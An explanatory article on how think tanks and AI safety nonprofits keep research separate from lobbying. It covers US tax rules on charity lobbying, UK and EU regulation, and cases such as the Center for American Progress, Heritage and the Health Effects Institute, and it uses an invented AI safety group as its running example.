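# Keeping research separate from lobbying: firewalls, disclosure rules and their use by AI safety groups

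## What research needs protecting from, and what the law requires

A firewall is a set of rules that keeps a policy research organization's lobbyists and funders from deciding what its researchers study, find or publish. Think tanks, national academies and campaigning charities use firewalls of varying strength, along with rules on disclosing money and personal interests. They do so because readers who know that a group wants a law passed have good reason to wonder whether that wish shaped its findings. AI safety groups, nonprofits that work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, invite the same suspicion when they publish studies of AI risk and also press legislators to act on it.

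Advocacy here means any public effort to promote a policy or cause, such as publishing an essay on why governments should take AI risk seriously. Lobbying is narrower. It means trying to influence specific legislation, either by approaching lawmakers or by urging the public to contact them. An example is asking a senator to vote for a particular bill.

### Where pressure enters

The Lindenfield Institute, an invented example, spends $3 million a year and employs a dozen researchers and two lobbyists. It is campaigning for a state bill that would make developers of the largest AI models pay for outside safety testing before release. Its researchers are studying whether outside testers find faults that the developers' own tests missed. Even though nobody at Lindenfield is dishonest, the campaign can bias the research at five points.

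A campaign can bias research by influencing the choice of question before anyone collects data, even if every number in the resulting report is correct. Lindenfield could study how often outside testers catch faults the developer missed, or what the testing would cost a small developer. Both are fair questions about the bill. But an answer about missed faults will probably help the campaign and an answer about costs probably won't, so a director with money for one study will tend to find the question about missed faults more urgent.

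Researchers also have to make decisions about method, such as what counts as a "serious" fault, which models to include in the sample, and how to treat a fault that the developer had noticed but not fixed. Each decision has more than one defensible option, and the researchers can often guess which option gives the bigger number.

Suppose the team looks at 40 models. Outside testers found new faults in nine of them, and in three of those nine the fault was serious. The summary could truthfully open with either "Outside testing catches serious faults that developers miss" or "In 37 of 40 models, outside testing turned up no new serious fault." Lindenfield's lobbyists clearly prefer one of these openings, and the summary is the part a busy legislative aide will read.

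Lobbying can also affect when research is published. Suppose a committee hearing is three weeks away, and a colleague wants six weeks to recheck how the team classified the faults. Because the result is strong, someone argues for publishing before the hearing. If it had been weak, someone would have argued for waiting until after the vote.

The last point is the decision whether to publish at all. A year earlier, a Lindenfield researcher might have worked out that the bill's size threshold would miss most of the models that worried her, and written a memo that never became a paper. Outsiders have almost no way to catch this, because there is no published text to criticize.

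### A funder's interest and the campaign's interest

A group like Lindenfield faces pressure from a funder's interest in the result and from its own interest in winning its campaign. People often don't distinguish between the two.

As an example of a funder's interest, imagine that a third of Lindenfield's budget comes from a company that sells safety testing and would profit from the bill. The company could influence the research without asking for anything. If its funding is earmarked, meaning given for a named project rather than for general support, the researchers know who is funding their project and when the grant comes up for renewal.

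Even if the company were not involved and Lindenfield had an endowment with no conditions, a weak finding would embarrass its lobbyists, its director and many of its staff. The lobbyists have told a senator's office that the evidence is coming, the director has said on television that outside testing works, and many of the staff took the job because they believe in the bill.

A group that says "we take no money from AI companies" therefore addresses the concern that funders influence its research, but not the concern that its own campaign does. Conversely, a university laboratory that has never backed a bill may have a sponsor with a great deal at stake. In many cases both pressures will be present and will push in the same direction, since a foundation can choose to fund a group because it likes the group's campaign. It may then be impossible to tell which pressure biased the research.

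At least one regulator has separated concerns about funding from concerns about policy positions. In a letter closing its case on the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, the Charity Commission (2025), which regulates charities in England and Wales, listed a perceived lack of transparency about funding as one concern and perceived "pre-determined policy positions" as another. Fixed positions are not quite the same as a campaign, because a think tank can hold them for decades without backing any bill, but they pose much the same danger to research.

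Four safeguards recur in the rules that organizations adopt, and they do not all aim at the same pressure.

Separate staff and boards keep the people who run the campaign from supervising the researchers. Groups often do this by moving the lobbying into a legally separate sister organization with the same cause. This is meant to protect the research from the campaign's interests, but a donor who funds both organizations has as much influence over the research as before.

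Funding disclosure means publishing who pays an organization, how much, and for what. Readers can then see the funder's interest, but they have to correct for it themselves. Disclosure adds little about Lindenfield's own stake in the bill, which anyone can find on Lindenfield's website.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could impair a person's objectivity, or appear to. Authors and board members declare such ties in a conflict-of-interest statement, then recuse themselves from the work or decisions the ties affect. A form that asks only about shares and consulting fees would miss a researcher's unpaid seat on a campaign's steering committee, which a question about unpaid roles would reveal.

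In publication review, people who did not write a report and do not answer to its sponsor check it before release. Review is meant to counter both pressures, since a reviewer can spot a slanted definition or an inflated summary without knowing who wanted it. For Lindenfield, the reviewers should not answer to the campaign director either. Review does not catch studies that were never commissioned or memos that were withheld.

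### What US tax law requires

The lobbying law that affects an American group like Lindenfield is mainly tax law. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under I.R.C. Section 501(c)* (2024) counts about thirty types of organization that are tax-exempt under section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, two of which matter here. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, a category that includes scientific and educational bodies. Its donors can deduct their gifts, and in return it must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization. It pays no income tax on its exempt work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, it may make lobbying its primary activity.

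The clearest explanation for the split is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Taxation With Representation was a nonprofit with views on federal tax policy. It had replaced two older organizations, a 501(c)(3) that published a journal and brought lawsuits and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. It wanted to do all of this as a single 501(c)(3) and pay for the lobbying with tax-deductible gifts. When the IRS refused, the group sued. It argued that the limit on lobbying burdened its freedom of speech and that Congress had treated it unequally, because veterans' organizations may use deductible gifts to lobby without limit.

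The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the group. It reasoned that tax exemption and deductibility work much like cash grants from the public, and that Congress may decline to pay for lobbying without infringing anyone's right to lobby. The group could go back to having two bodies, provided that the charity did not subsidize the lobbying arm. According to a footnote in the ruling, the IRS apparently required the two bodies to be separately incorporated and to keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. The footnote sets no condition on who chooses the charity's research topics or edits its reports, so having a sister organization does not in itself imply a firewall.

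By default, the IRS uses a "substantial part" test to decide whether a charity lobbies too much, weighing all the circumstances, including the money spent and the hours that paid staff and volunteers put in. The test has no numerical limit. Most charities can instead elect, under section 501(h), to have the IRS judge them on spending alone, but churches and private foundations cannot. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a private foundation's spending on attempts to influence legislation is taxable from the first dollar, with some exceptions.

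*Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR, defines lobbying for charities that make the election. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Communications with other officials also count if those officials may help write the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that meets the same conditions and also encourages people to act. A communication does this if it tells readers to contact a legislator, prints a legislator's telephone number, encloses a postcard to send, or names the legislators who are undecided. "Specific legislation" includes a proposal that nobody has yet introduced.

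Much ordinary campaigning falls outside these definitions. A newsletter article that praises a pending bill and recommends its enactment is not grassroots lobbying unless it also calls on readers to act. A letter proposing detailed rules to a government agency is not lobbying either, because an agency is not a legislative body. Nor is technical advice to a committee that has asked for it in writing. Lindenfield could spend most of its year on such advocacy and use little of its lobbying allowance. A charity that has not made the election has less certainty, since the IRS defines lobbying broadly to include advocating "the adoption or rejection of legislation."

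The allowance itself comes from a sliding scale in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*:

| Spending on exempt purposes in the year | Ceiling on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of that spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| Over $1.5 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million, to a maximum of $1 million |

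Lindenfield's $3 million is $1.5 million above the last threshold. Five percent of that excess is $75,000, and adding the $225,000 allowed on the first $1.5 million gives a ceiling of $300,000, a tenth of the budget. Lindenfield may spend no more than a quarter of the ceiling, or $75,000, on grassroots lobbying. The $3 million must be spending on the charity's purposes, which includes administration and the lobbying itself but not the costs of a separate fundraising unit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* shows that a charity reaches the $1 million maximum at $17 million of spending, and beyond that the permitted share keeps shrinking.

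A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on its excess total lobbying or its excess grassroots lobbying, whichever is larger. If Lindenfield spends $200,000 on lobbying in a year, including $115,000 on mailings that ask people to call their senators, its total is under the $300,000 limit but its grassroots spending is $40,000 over, so it owes $10,000. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

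### The exception for nonpartisan analysis

The most useful part of the regulation for a research group is the exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research." Making the results of such work available does not count as either kind of lobbying. Nonpartisan work may argue for a position, as long as it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusion. The organization also cannot send it only to people interested in one side.

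The regulation illustrates this with examples about pesticides. In one, an organization's study concludes that a pesticide is extremely harmful, calls a Senate bill to ban it a much needed remedy, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study still qualifies for the exception because it also sets out the pesticide's known or potential advantages. It would no longer qualify if it included a sentence telling readers to write to the undecided senators. A fact sheet that reports the experiments supporting a ban but omits those against it does not qualify either.

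Lindenfield's report can therefore endorse the testing bill without reducing the $300,000, as long as it includes the 37 models as well as the three and does not tell anyone to call their legislators.

This exception is the closest the lobbying rules come to protecting findings. Its definition requires an "independent and objective exposition," so a group that wants the exception has a financial reason to include inconvenient facts. If a charity times part of a research series to sway a specific proposal, the cost of that part becomes a lobbying expense. But a one-sided report remains lawful, and the penalty is a change in the accounts. If the report expresses a view on a bill and goes to legislators, its cost counts against the charity's lobbying ceiling. If it goes to the public without encouraging them to act, its cost may not count at all.

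Two of the regulation's examples closely resemble the case that critics of campaigning think tanks have in mind. In the first, an organization planning a lobbying campaign on illegal drug use spends $5,000 on a full and fair report "primarily for use in the lobbying campaign." It keeps copies at its office, does nothing to circulate them, and then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The report is grassroots lobbying, and its research costs count as lobbying spending. The second example is the same, except that before the mailing the organization sends the report to universities and newspapers, without the letter, and advertises it in its newsletter. In that case only the letter and the copying and mailing count as lobbying, not the $5,000. The organization had the same reason for doing the research in both examples, but the research costs are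 treated differently because of how it distributed the report.

When a charity later uses a report for grassroots lobbying, only the costs it paid less than six months before that use can count as lobbying expenses. If Lindenfield paid for its study in January and first mails it out with a call to action in September, the research costs don't count as lobbying expenses, whatever its motive was.

These rules protect the tax subsidy by keeping deductible gifts from paying for more lobbying than Congress has agreed to support. They do not require a charity to prevent its lobbying campaign from influencing its research findings.

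The same holds for each safeguard in the tax rules. The regulation reproduced in Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* requires an electing charity to record the portion of employees' pay that goes on lobbying. A Lindenfield researcher may work on the study from Monday to Thursday and lobby for the bill on Friday, provided that the charity records Friday's pay as lobbying. Section 4911 covers overlapping directors, but its purpose there is to add together the lobbying of two affiliated 501(c)(3) charities so that they cannot claim two ceilings.

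A charity reports its substantial donors to the IRS, but information that would identify them is generally not open to the public (Congressional Research Service, 2010). In one of the pesticide examples, a funder pays a professor for a book, takes no position and leaves the content alone, but the exception does not depend on such independence from a sponsor. The organization whose study named the undecided senators had researched, written and printed it in-house.

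### The EU and Britain

European Union rules rely mainly on disclosure. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) set up a mandatory transparency register for "interest representatives," a term that covers any organization trying to influence EU decisions. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, covered activities include attempts to shape policy as well as legislation, so the scope is broader than the American definition of lobbying. The register is meant to show whose interests an organization represents and what resources it uses, including donations and sponsorship. Such disclosure helps guard against hidden funders, but does much less about a group whose campaign is already public.

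Charity law in England and Wales regulates research more closely than American law does. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change would serve its charitable purpose, but changing the law cannot itself be that purpose. There is no spending scale, and a charity can even put all its resources into political activity for a period. It may also work alongside a campaigning body that is not a charity, much as an American 501(c)(3) does with a 501(c)(4). The larger difference is that an educational charity's research must meet a standard. In the Commission's *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024), its then chair, Orlando Fraser, wrote that the regulator expects think tanks' research to be open-minded and their conclusions "not to be predetermined," though a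 think tank may lean left or right. The Commission's *Legatum Institute Foundation case report* applied a similar standard to a paper on Brexit. The charity could write from a free-trade perspective, but it should have made clear that free trade was one possible aim among several and given balanced evidence for choosing it.

A case that the regulator closed in July 2024 shows how this can lead a charity toward the safeguards described above. The Charity Commission's *Regulator concludes case into climate change think tank following changes* concerns the Global Warming Policy Foundation, whose research and funding had drawn complaints. During the case, the trustees began inviting outside comment on papers before publication. The foundation's campaigning subsidiary had already changed its name to Net Zero Watch, and the trustees planned to give up ownership of it. A person with roles at both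 the foundation and its American sister body took no part in funding decisions. These measures cover publication review, separation and recusal, but not funding disclosure. The regulator noted that the law does not require charities to reveal their sources of income.

Enforcement is slow and fairly gentle. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, complained about the Institute of Economic Affairs in March 2024. The Charity Commission at first declined to act, then opened a case in May 2025 and closed it that November with formal advice. The advice is not a legal order, but trustees who ignore it risk a later finding of misconduct or mismanagement. In Civil Society's *Regulator issues guidance to think tank and closes case* (2025), the institute's chair called the complaint vexatious, and the head of the Good Law Project replied that the regulator does not issue formal advice unless it is needed.

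## The case for separate organizations, staff and boards

American tax law lets a charity's researcher spend every Friday lobbying, as long as the charity records that time correctly. People who want stronger separation care more about who has power over the researcher than about the records. They think nobody who lobbies should manage researchers, set their pay or edit their reports.

Financial regulators have written unusually detailed rules based on this principle. During the stock boom of the late 1990s, analysts at large American investment banks published research on companies whose business the banks' dealmakers hoped to win. Investigators later found emails in which some analysts ridiculed shares they were recommending to the public. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, now bars investment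 bankers from supervising research analysts, influencing their pay or the research budget, or reviewing their reports before publication. A think tank that applied the same rule to its lobbyists would have a strict firewall.

The main argument for such a rule is that honest people can't reliably correct for their own interests. Suppose Lindenfield's campaign director writes the researchers' annual reviews. The director never asks for a particular result, but a researcher choosing between two defensible definitions of a "serious" fault knows which one her boss hopes for, and she may sincerely come to believe it is the better one. Having a different boss might help, but a promise to be objective won't help much, because she doesn't know she is breaking it.

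Outsiders can also check separation more easily than good intentions. A legislative aide, for example, can look up who sits on the board and who runs the research department. Lobbyists benefit too, because they can truthfully tell her that they had no power to change the report she is reading.

Separation has drawbacks. A second organization needs its own directors, accounts and tax return, and separating the staff can deprive researchers of advice from lobbyists, who often know better which questions legislators need answered. A firewall can let lobbyists suggest questions while someone else decides which to study, but a group with a dozen researchers may struggle to find a person for that role.

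### Separate jobs in one office

The lightest form of separation doesn't require a new organization. Lindenfield could keep its one board and one executive director but put its researchers under a research director and its two lobbyists under a campaign director. The lobbyists would get each report on the same day as the public.

This would cost almost nothing and would deal with much of the everyday pressure on researchers. A lobbyist who wanted the study published before the committee hearing could no longer tell them to skip their six weeks of rechecking.

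She could, however, ask the executive director, who has authority over both departments and has already said on television that outside testing works. The board also wants the bill to pass. Under pressure, staff also tend to take on work outside their job descriptions. When a senator's office asks for someone who understands the numbers, the natural choice is the researcher who produced them, and after a few such meetings the researcher is part of the campaign.

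### Sister organizations

The next step is to move the lobbying into a separate corporation, usually a 501(c)(4), with its own board, bank account and tax return. The new corporation rarely needs a full staff, so the two organizations sign a cost-sharing agreement. One employs everybody and pays the rent, and the other reimburses its share of the costs.

If a Lindenfield analyst earning $100,000 a year worked one day a week for the sister organization, it would owe Lindenfield $20,000 a year, plus a fifth of the analyst's benefits and office costs. Staff need to record their time so that the bill is accurate and the charity does not subsidize the lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a broadly similar sister organization.

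The Center for American Progress (CAP), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, is a charity, and the Center for American Progress Action Fund is a legally separate 501(c)(4). In 2024 they shared a chief executive, Patrick Gaspard, but their boards barely overlapped. Grantable's *Center for American Progress*, a summary of CAP's tax filings, lists eight directors for that year, and ProPublica's *Center For American Progress Action Fund* lists seven for the Action Fund. Only Gaspard is on both lists.

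The boards were more closely linked in 2013, when CAP's founder, John Podesta, chaired both. He later stepped down from both positions, but ProPublica's *Center For American Progress* shows him chairing CAP's board again in 2021 and for much of 2022, while he was also a director of the Action Fund.

The executives overlap more than the directors do. Four officers appear in both organizations' 2024 filings, and each drew a salary from both:

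| Officer in 2024 | Weekly hours at CAP | Pay from CAP | Pay from the Action Fund | Action Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Gaspard, chief executive | 37 | $393,223 | $31,883 | 7.5% |
| Deanna Nesburg, chief financial officer | 34 | $197,754 | $34,898 | 15% |
| Gypsy Moore, general counsel | 34 | $205,597 | $36,282 | 15% |
| Rozina Kiflom, deputy general counsel | 34 | $96,042 | $16,949 | 15% |

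The shares match the hours, since someone who works 34 hours of a 40-hour week for CAP has 15% of the week left for the Action Fund. But three people are unlikely to have divided their year in exactly the same proportion, so the figures look more like the result of a standing formula than of timesheets. That may be acceptable accounting, but it means outsiders can't learn much from the split about what these officers did from day to day.

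The two organizations have almost no separation between their ordinary employees. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the Action Fund reported 244 employees but explained that it hires nobody directly. CAP employs the staff of both organizations under a cost-sharing agreement that both boards approved, and the Action Fund pays its share. The Action Fund's wage bill that year was about $4.5 million, or roughly $18,000 for each of the 244, so most of them must have given it only a small part of their time. Ballotpedia's *Center for American Progress* put CAP's staff at over 275 in July 2025, so the 244 may well have included most of the think tank's staff.

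The people who serve both the Center for American Progress and the Action Fund, which calls itself CAP Action, include policy staff. CAP Action's staff page lists the vice presidents for technology policy and health policy and the senior vice presidents for education and for energy and environment. The Center's staff page lists several of the same posts, as well as CAP Action's interim executive director.

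The Action Fund does some research itself. In 2023 it spent about $511,000 on policy programs, which it described as research and analysis, compared with $8.3 million on outreach and advocacy.

The filing still calls CAP an "unrelated" organization, because on this tax form "related" mostly means that one body controls the other or that the same people control both. Sharing one director out of seven falls well short of control. The label doesn't indicate whether a lobbyist can influence a report.

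CAP's arrangement is mixed when judged by the three powers in the brokerage rule. The charity employs the lobbying staff, so the lobbying arm does not employ the researchers. But the same human resources department sets pay on both sides in consultation with the executive team, and one person has led both organizations. Gaspard's successor, Neera Tanden, is also chief executive of both, according to the Milken Institute's *Neera Tanden*. The Action Fund also has its own president. In the 2023 filing, Navin Nayak held that post and worked 33 hours a week, compared with Gaspard's three. The Action Fund has since named a new president, Carlissia Graham, who came from advocacy and political philanthropy. A separate president can run the campaign day to day, but the chief executive still has a stake in both sides.

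The stated aim of the Action Fund's conflict-of-interest policy is to keep the outside financial interests of directors, officers and employees from influencing the organization's activities. An employee who wants a bill to pass because she has spent a year campaigning for it has no such interest to declare, so the policy does not cover her case.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, started a lobbying arm, Heritage Action for America, in 2010. According to the Capital Research Center's *Heritage Foundation Spins Off New Advocacy Group*, Heritage Action planned to begin with 8 to 12 staff in separate offices, while the Foundation had 255 staff. It would promote legislation by using the Foundation's research and mobilizing the Foundation's 600,000 donor members. Its first leader, Michael Needham, had been chief of staff to the Foundation's president.

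A lobbying group can use a think tank's research without influencing it. If Heritage's researchers finished their work and Heritage Action then picked up whatever was useful, the firewall would be intact. The risk is that the lobbying group starts deciding what research should be done, based on what its campaign needs.

In the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), its leadership wrote that the Foundation and Heritage Action had "started working closer than ever." Staff had rallied around seven policy priorities, with "cross-functional campaign teams" pursuing goals for each one across the whole enterprise. The report presents this as an achievement, and it probably is one for an organization that wants to change policy, but it is close to the opposite of a firewall.

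Accounts differ on who runs the Heritage Foundation and its lobbying arm, Heritage Action. Ballotpedia's *The Heritage Foundation* describes the Foundation as "run independently from" Heritage Action and names Kevin Roberts as the Foundation's president. The encyclopedia entry *Heritage Action* names Roberts as president of Heritage Action too. Both statements could be true if someone else manages Heritage Action day to day. Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Action Bumps Up Lobby Budget as New Leader Takes Over* (2026) reported that Heritage Action named a new leader in April 2026, Steve Chartan, a former chief of staff to Senator Ted Cruz. Heritage Action's federal lobbying spending rose from $20,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to $250,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

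### Research bodies that take no position

A research organization can go further and refuse to lobby or recommend policies at all. The Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls and demographic studies, takes no policy positions. But its parent organization, the Pew Charitable Trusts, which provides most of its money, campaigns on issues such as ocean conservation.

Under this arrangement, the researchers' organization isn't promoting a bill that an awkward finding could damage. If a Pew poll shows falling support for an environmental measure, nobody at the Center has to explain it to a senator. The parent organization could still put pressure on the researchers, since it funds their work and might prefer some questions to others. The rule therefore works best when the research body also has its own leadership and a secure budget.

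The drawback is that the people who know the evidence best stay out of the debate about what to do with it. If Lindenfield adopted the rule, the researcher who found that the bill's size threshold would miss the most worrying models could publish that finding but not propose a better threshold. Many policy researchers would consider that a waste of their expertise, and groups founded to reduce a particular danger may think it defeats their purpose.

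### The Health Effects Institute

The most thorough design of this kind comes from air pollution research. By the late 1970s, car makers distrusted vehicle exhaust studies from their federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and environmental groups distrusted studies from car makers. In 1980 the EPA and the motor vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Massachusetts to do research that both sides would accept. Each agreed to pay half of its core budget.

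Two sponsors who usually want opposite answers fund HEI jointly, so neither can expect the institute to lean its way without the other noticing. As further safeguards, HEI has an independent board and divides the scientific work between two committees of outside experts.

The Research Committee consults the sponsors about their needs and decides what to study. It then invites proposals from scientists, picks the projects and follows their progress. When a project ends, the investigators' report goes to the Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or overseeing the study and so have no reason to defend it. They question the investigators, ask for revisions and write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. HEI publishes its results whichever sponsor they favor and makes no policy recommendations.

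This covers most of the points at which a campaign could bias Lindenfield's work. Scientists outside the sponsors' control choose the questions, and a separate group examines the methods. The commentary gives readers a second summary by people who did not do the study. The commitment to publish makes it hard to withhold an unwelcome result. HEI also never campaigns for a rule, so it has no campaign of its own that a result could help or hurt.

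The design faced its hardest test over two studies of fine particles, specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometers across. In the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, C. Arden Pope and colleagues published a study of more than 500,000 adults, using American Cancer Society records. They found that the death rate was 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

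In 1997 the EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set the first national limits on fine particles. The agency estimated that the limits would prevent about 15,000 early deaths a year. Industry groups expected to spend billions of dollars complying, and they and their allies in Congress demanded the underlying data so they could check the results. The Harvard researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

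Both positions were reasonable, because the rule was expensive enough to justify an outside check and the participants had not agreed to let strangers read their medical histories. Harvard asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis. HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee it, and the panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team got access to the data that the industry's own consultants had not been able to get.

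Krewski's team began with an audit, comparing samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates and then repeating the published calculations. It found some errors, including a programming fault that had dropped a small amount of follow-up time from the Six Cities data. After correction, the estimates in both studies were within a couple of percentage points of the originals.

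The team then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models. It added factors that the original researchers had left out or treated more simply, such as exposure to dust at work, local income and climate, and it accounted for similarities between neighboring cities. The link between particles and deaths weakened in some of these analyses but persisted overall.

The reanalysis also found that the link was stronger among people who had not finished high school, though the team could not determine why from the data. In the Cancer Society data, sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths, and including it in the model shrank the estimated effect of fine particles. Opponents of the particle limits could use that result, but HEI published it with the rest in July 2000. A separate panel drawn from the Review Committee concluded that the reanalysis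 largely confirmed the original findings, but cautioned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

The project shows that the arrangement can produce a finding that one of the sponsors had strong reasons not to want. But we can't tell whether the safeguards were necessary, since honest scientists might have reached the same answer under weaker rules. The reanalysis also came three years after the EPA set the limits. The argument over the two studies' data continued, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for it.

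Few groups could copy HEI in full. It depends on two sponsors with opposing interests, both willing to pay for research whose findings neither controls, and on enough outside experts to fill two committees.

### Do shared names, leaders and donors defeat the purpose?

Critics of sister organizations argue that legal separation is mostly paperwork. They say that if two bodies share a name, a chief executive and many donors, the researchers will know what the lobbyists want even if no lobbyist supervises them.

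Heritage's critics have made a similar argument about the whole institution. DeSmog's *Heritage Foundation* quotes a 2014 *New York Times* article saying that the think tank, long an incubator of ideas, had become "more of a political organization." Legislators don't always distinguish between the Foundation and its sister organization, Heritage Action. In 2013 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, barred Foundation staff from its weekly meetings because Heritage Action had lobbied against a farm bill that many members supported.

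Money also moves between the paired organizations. Kindora's *The Heritage Foundation* shows grants from the Foundation to Heritage Action in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2017 CAP was the only donor to give its Action Fund $1 million or more, according to the Action Fund's list of supporters. CAP's largest grant in 2024, $3.6 million, appears to have gone to the Action Fund, whose revenue that year was $22.4 million.

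Outside donors are harder to trace, because neither the Center for American Progress (CAP) nor the Action Fund has published a donor list since early 2025. Both bar corporate and foreign government donors from funding specific research. Such donors gave less than 2.5% of CAP's 2025 contributions, and this rule does not mention the individuals and foundations who gave 95.7%. The Action Fund reports in *Our Supporters* that it received no corporate or foreign government money that year, so the rule did not affect any of its funding.

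Defenders of separation can reply that critics should worry most about a shared chief executive, who can choose the research director, settle a dispute about timing and decide not to release a memo. A shared chief financial officer has little influence over how a researcher defines a serious fault. Of the four officers whom CAP and the Action Fund shared in 2024, three worked in finance or law and the fourth was the chief executive.

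A second board has some value even when the staff are the same people. Seven of CAP's eight directors in 2024 were not on the Action Fund's board, and a research director whose findings had upset the campaign could have appealed to them. They might not have backed her, since people who join a think tank's board usually share its politics. Separate corporations also have to file separate tax returns, and without those, critics would know much less about the shared officers, their hours and their pay.

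As critics say, a sister organization is not in itself a firewall. CAP and Heritage set up separate corporations but let the same leaders or teams work for both organizations. HEI, however, took money from two sponsors with billions of dollars at stake and still published findings that were awkward for each of them, which suggests that shared donors are a smaller problem when people other than the donors choose and judge the research. Lindenfield could share its name, payroll and office with a lobbying arm and still get much of the benefit of separation. It would need a board with few campaigners, a chief executive who does not also run the lobbying arm, and a research director whom only that board can dismiss.

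## The case for disclosing funders and interests

Publishing a donor list takes far less work than setting up a second board. Transparify, which rated think tanks on how openly they reported their funding, told them that improving their disclosure usually took a few hours. Supporters of disclosure think it gives readers most of the protection they need.

Suppose a legislative aide reads Lindenfield's finding that outside testing catches serious faults. If she knows that a testing company paid for the study, she can check the definitions more carefully, look for the models in which testers found nothing, or ask someone with different backers. If she doesn't know, she may trust the study too much, or she may assume that all think tanks write what their funders want and ignore good work by groups with no stake in the bill.

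The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a less militarized foreign policy, makes this argument most fully in *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*, by Eli Clifton and Ben Freeman. Clifton and Freeman borrow a point from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who argued that conflict-of-interest rules exist so that nobody has to investigate motives. Readers can judge whether a researcher has a stake even though they can't judge whether she is sincere.

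Clifton and Freeman also expect disclosure to change behavior before anyone writes a report. A think tank that will have to name a donor has reason to think harder about taking the money. As more groups publish their donors, the holdouts look more suspicious, which pressures them to do the same.

In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, $250,000 for work that included a study of drone exports. The Emirati ambassador wrote to thank CNAS for the study, which he thought would help move the debate "in the right direction." CNAS then published a report recommending that the United States export military drones to the Emirates and other countries. The ambassador's emails became public only because someone leaked them to the press. They don't prove that the money changed the recommendation, since the researchers may have believed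 in it anyway. But a note in the report saying who had paid for the work would have let readers consider whether the money had influenced it.

Clifton and Freeman want more than a published donor list. Before a report comes out, they would have its authors check the list for anyone who might gain from the recommendations, and disclose that donor even if the gift was for something else. They reason that a grant for one project frees up funds for the others.

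### What a disclosure rule has to settle

Lindenfield's study of outside testing shows how two groups can both truthfully say they disclose their funding while giving readers very different information.

The study cost $400,000. The testing company that supplies a third of Lindenfield's budget, here called Tarnbrook Testing, gave $250,000 for the study and another $750,000 in general support. An early investor in Tarnbrook gave $150,000 and asked to stay anonymous. The lead author earned $12,000 consulting for Tarnbrook, work that ended 26 months before publication. Her husband owns $40,000 of Tarnbrook's shares.

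A disclosure rule first has to say whether donors can withhold their names. If the investor can stay anonymous, readers won't learn that two of Lindenfield's gifts come from people who would profit from the same bill.

A disclosure rule also has to specify how precisely to report amounts. The Center for Global Development publishes exact sums, but most think tanks sort donors into bands. The Council on Foreign Relations' top band for corporate members starts at $100,000, so, as the Quincy Institute points out, a $10 million gift would look the same as a $100,000 one. Tarnbrook's $1 million would fall in that band too.

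Some disclosure rules cover little besides earmarked money, because it has the most obvious connection to a study. A rule limited to earmarked gifts would not cover Tarnbrook's $750,000 in general support, which Lindenfield would probably find harder to replace than the project grant.

Thresholds keep lists readable but hide some ties. A $10,000 threshold for personal income would require disclosure of the author's consulting fee, but a $15,000 threshold would not. The look-back period matters just as much, because a rule that covers only the past year would miss the fee whatever its size.

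Disclosing family holdings is more awkward. The author would presumably benefit if her husband's shares rose, but he didn't write the report and may not want strangers to know what he owns.

The last choice is where to put the disclosure. An aide who receives the report by email is unlikely to look for a donor page. Some think tanks also replace the page every year, so a reader of an older report would need an internet archive to find out who was paying at the time.

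The table shows what a weak rule and a strong rule would tell the aide about the same facts.

| Fact | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's $250,000 for the study | Tarnbrook's name on the website, under "$100,000 and above" | The exact sum, on the report's first page |
| Tarnbrook's $750,000 in general support | No separate entry | The exact sum on the first page, with a note that Tarnbrook supplies a third of the budget and would profit from the bill |
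| The investor's $150,000 | "Anonymous," on the website | Her name, the sum and her stake in Tarnbrook |
| The author's $12,000 fee | Nothing, because the rule covers one year | The sum and dates, beside her name |
| Her husband's shares | Nothing, because the rule covers only authors | The holding and its value |

Lindenfield could comply with the weak rule and still publish a report that never mentions Tarnbrook. Even the strong rule doesn't require Lindenfield to disclose its own campaign for the bill, though doing so would take only one more sentence on the first page.

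### Brookings's written rules

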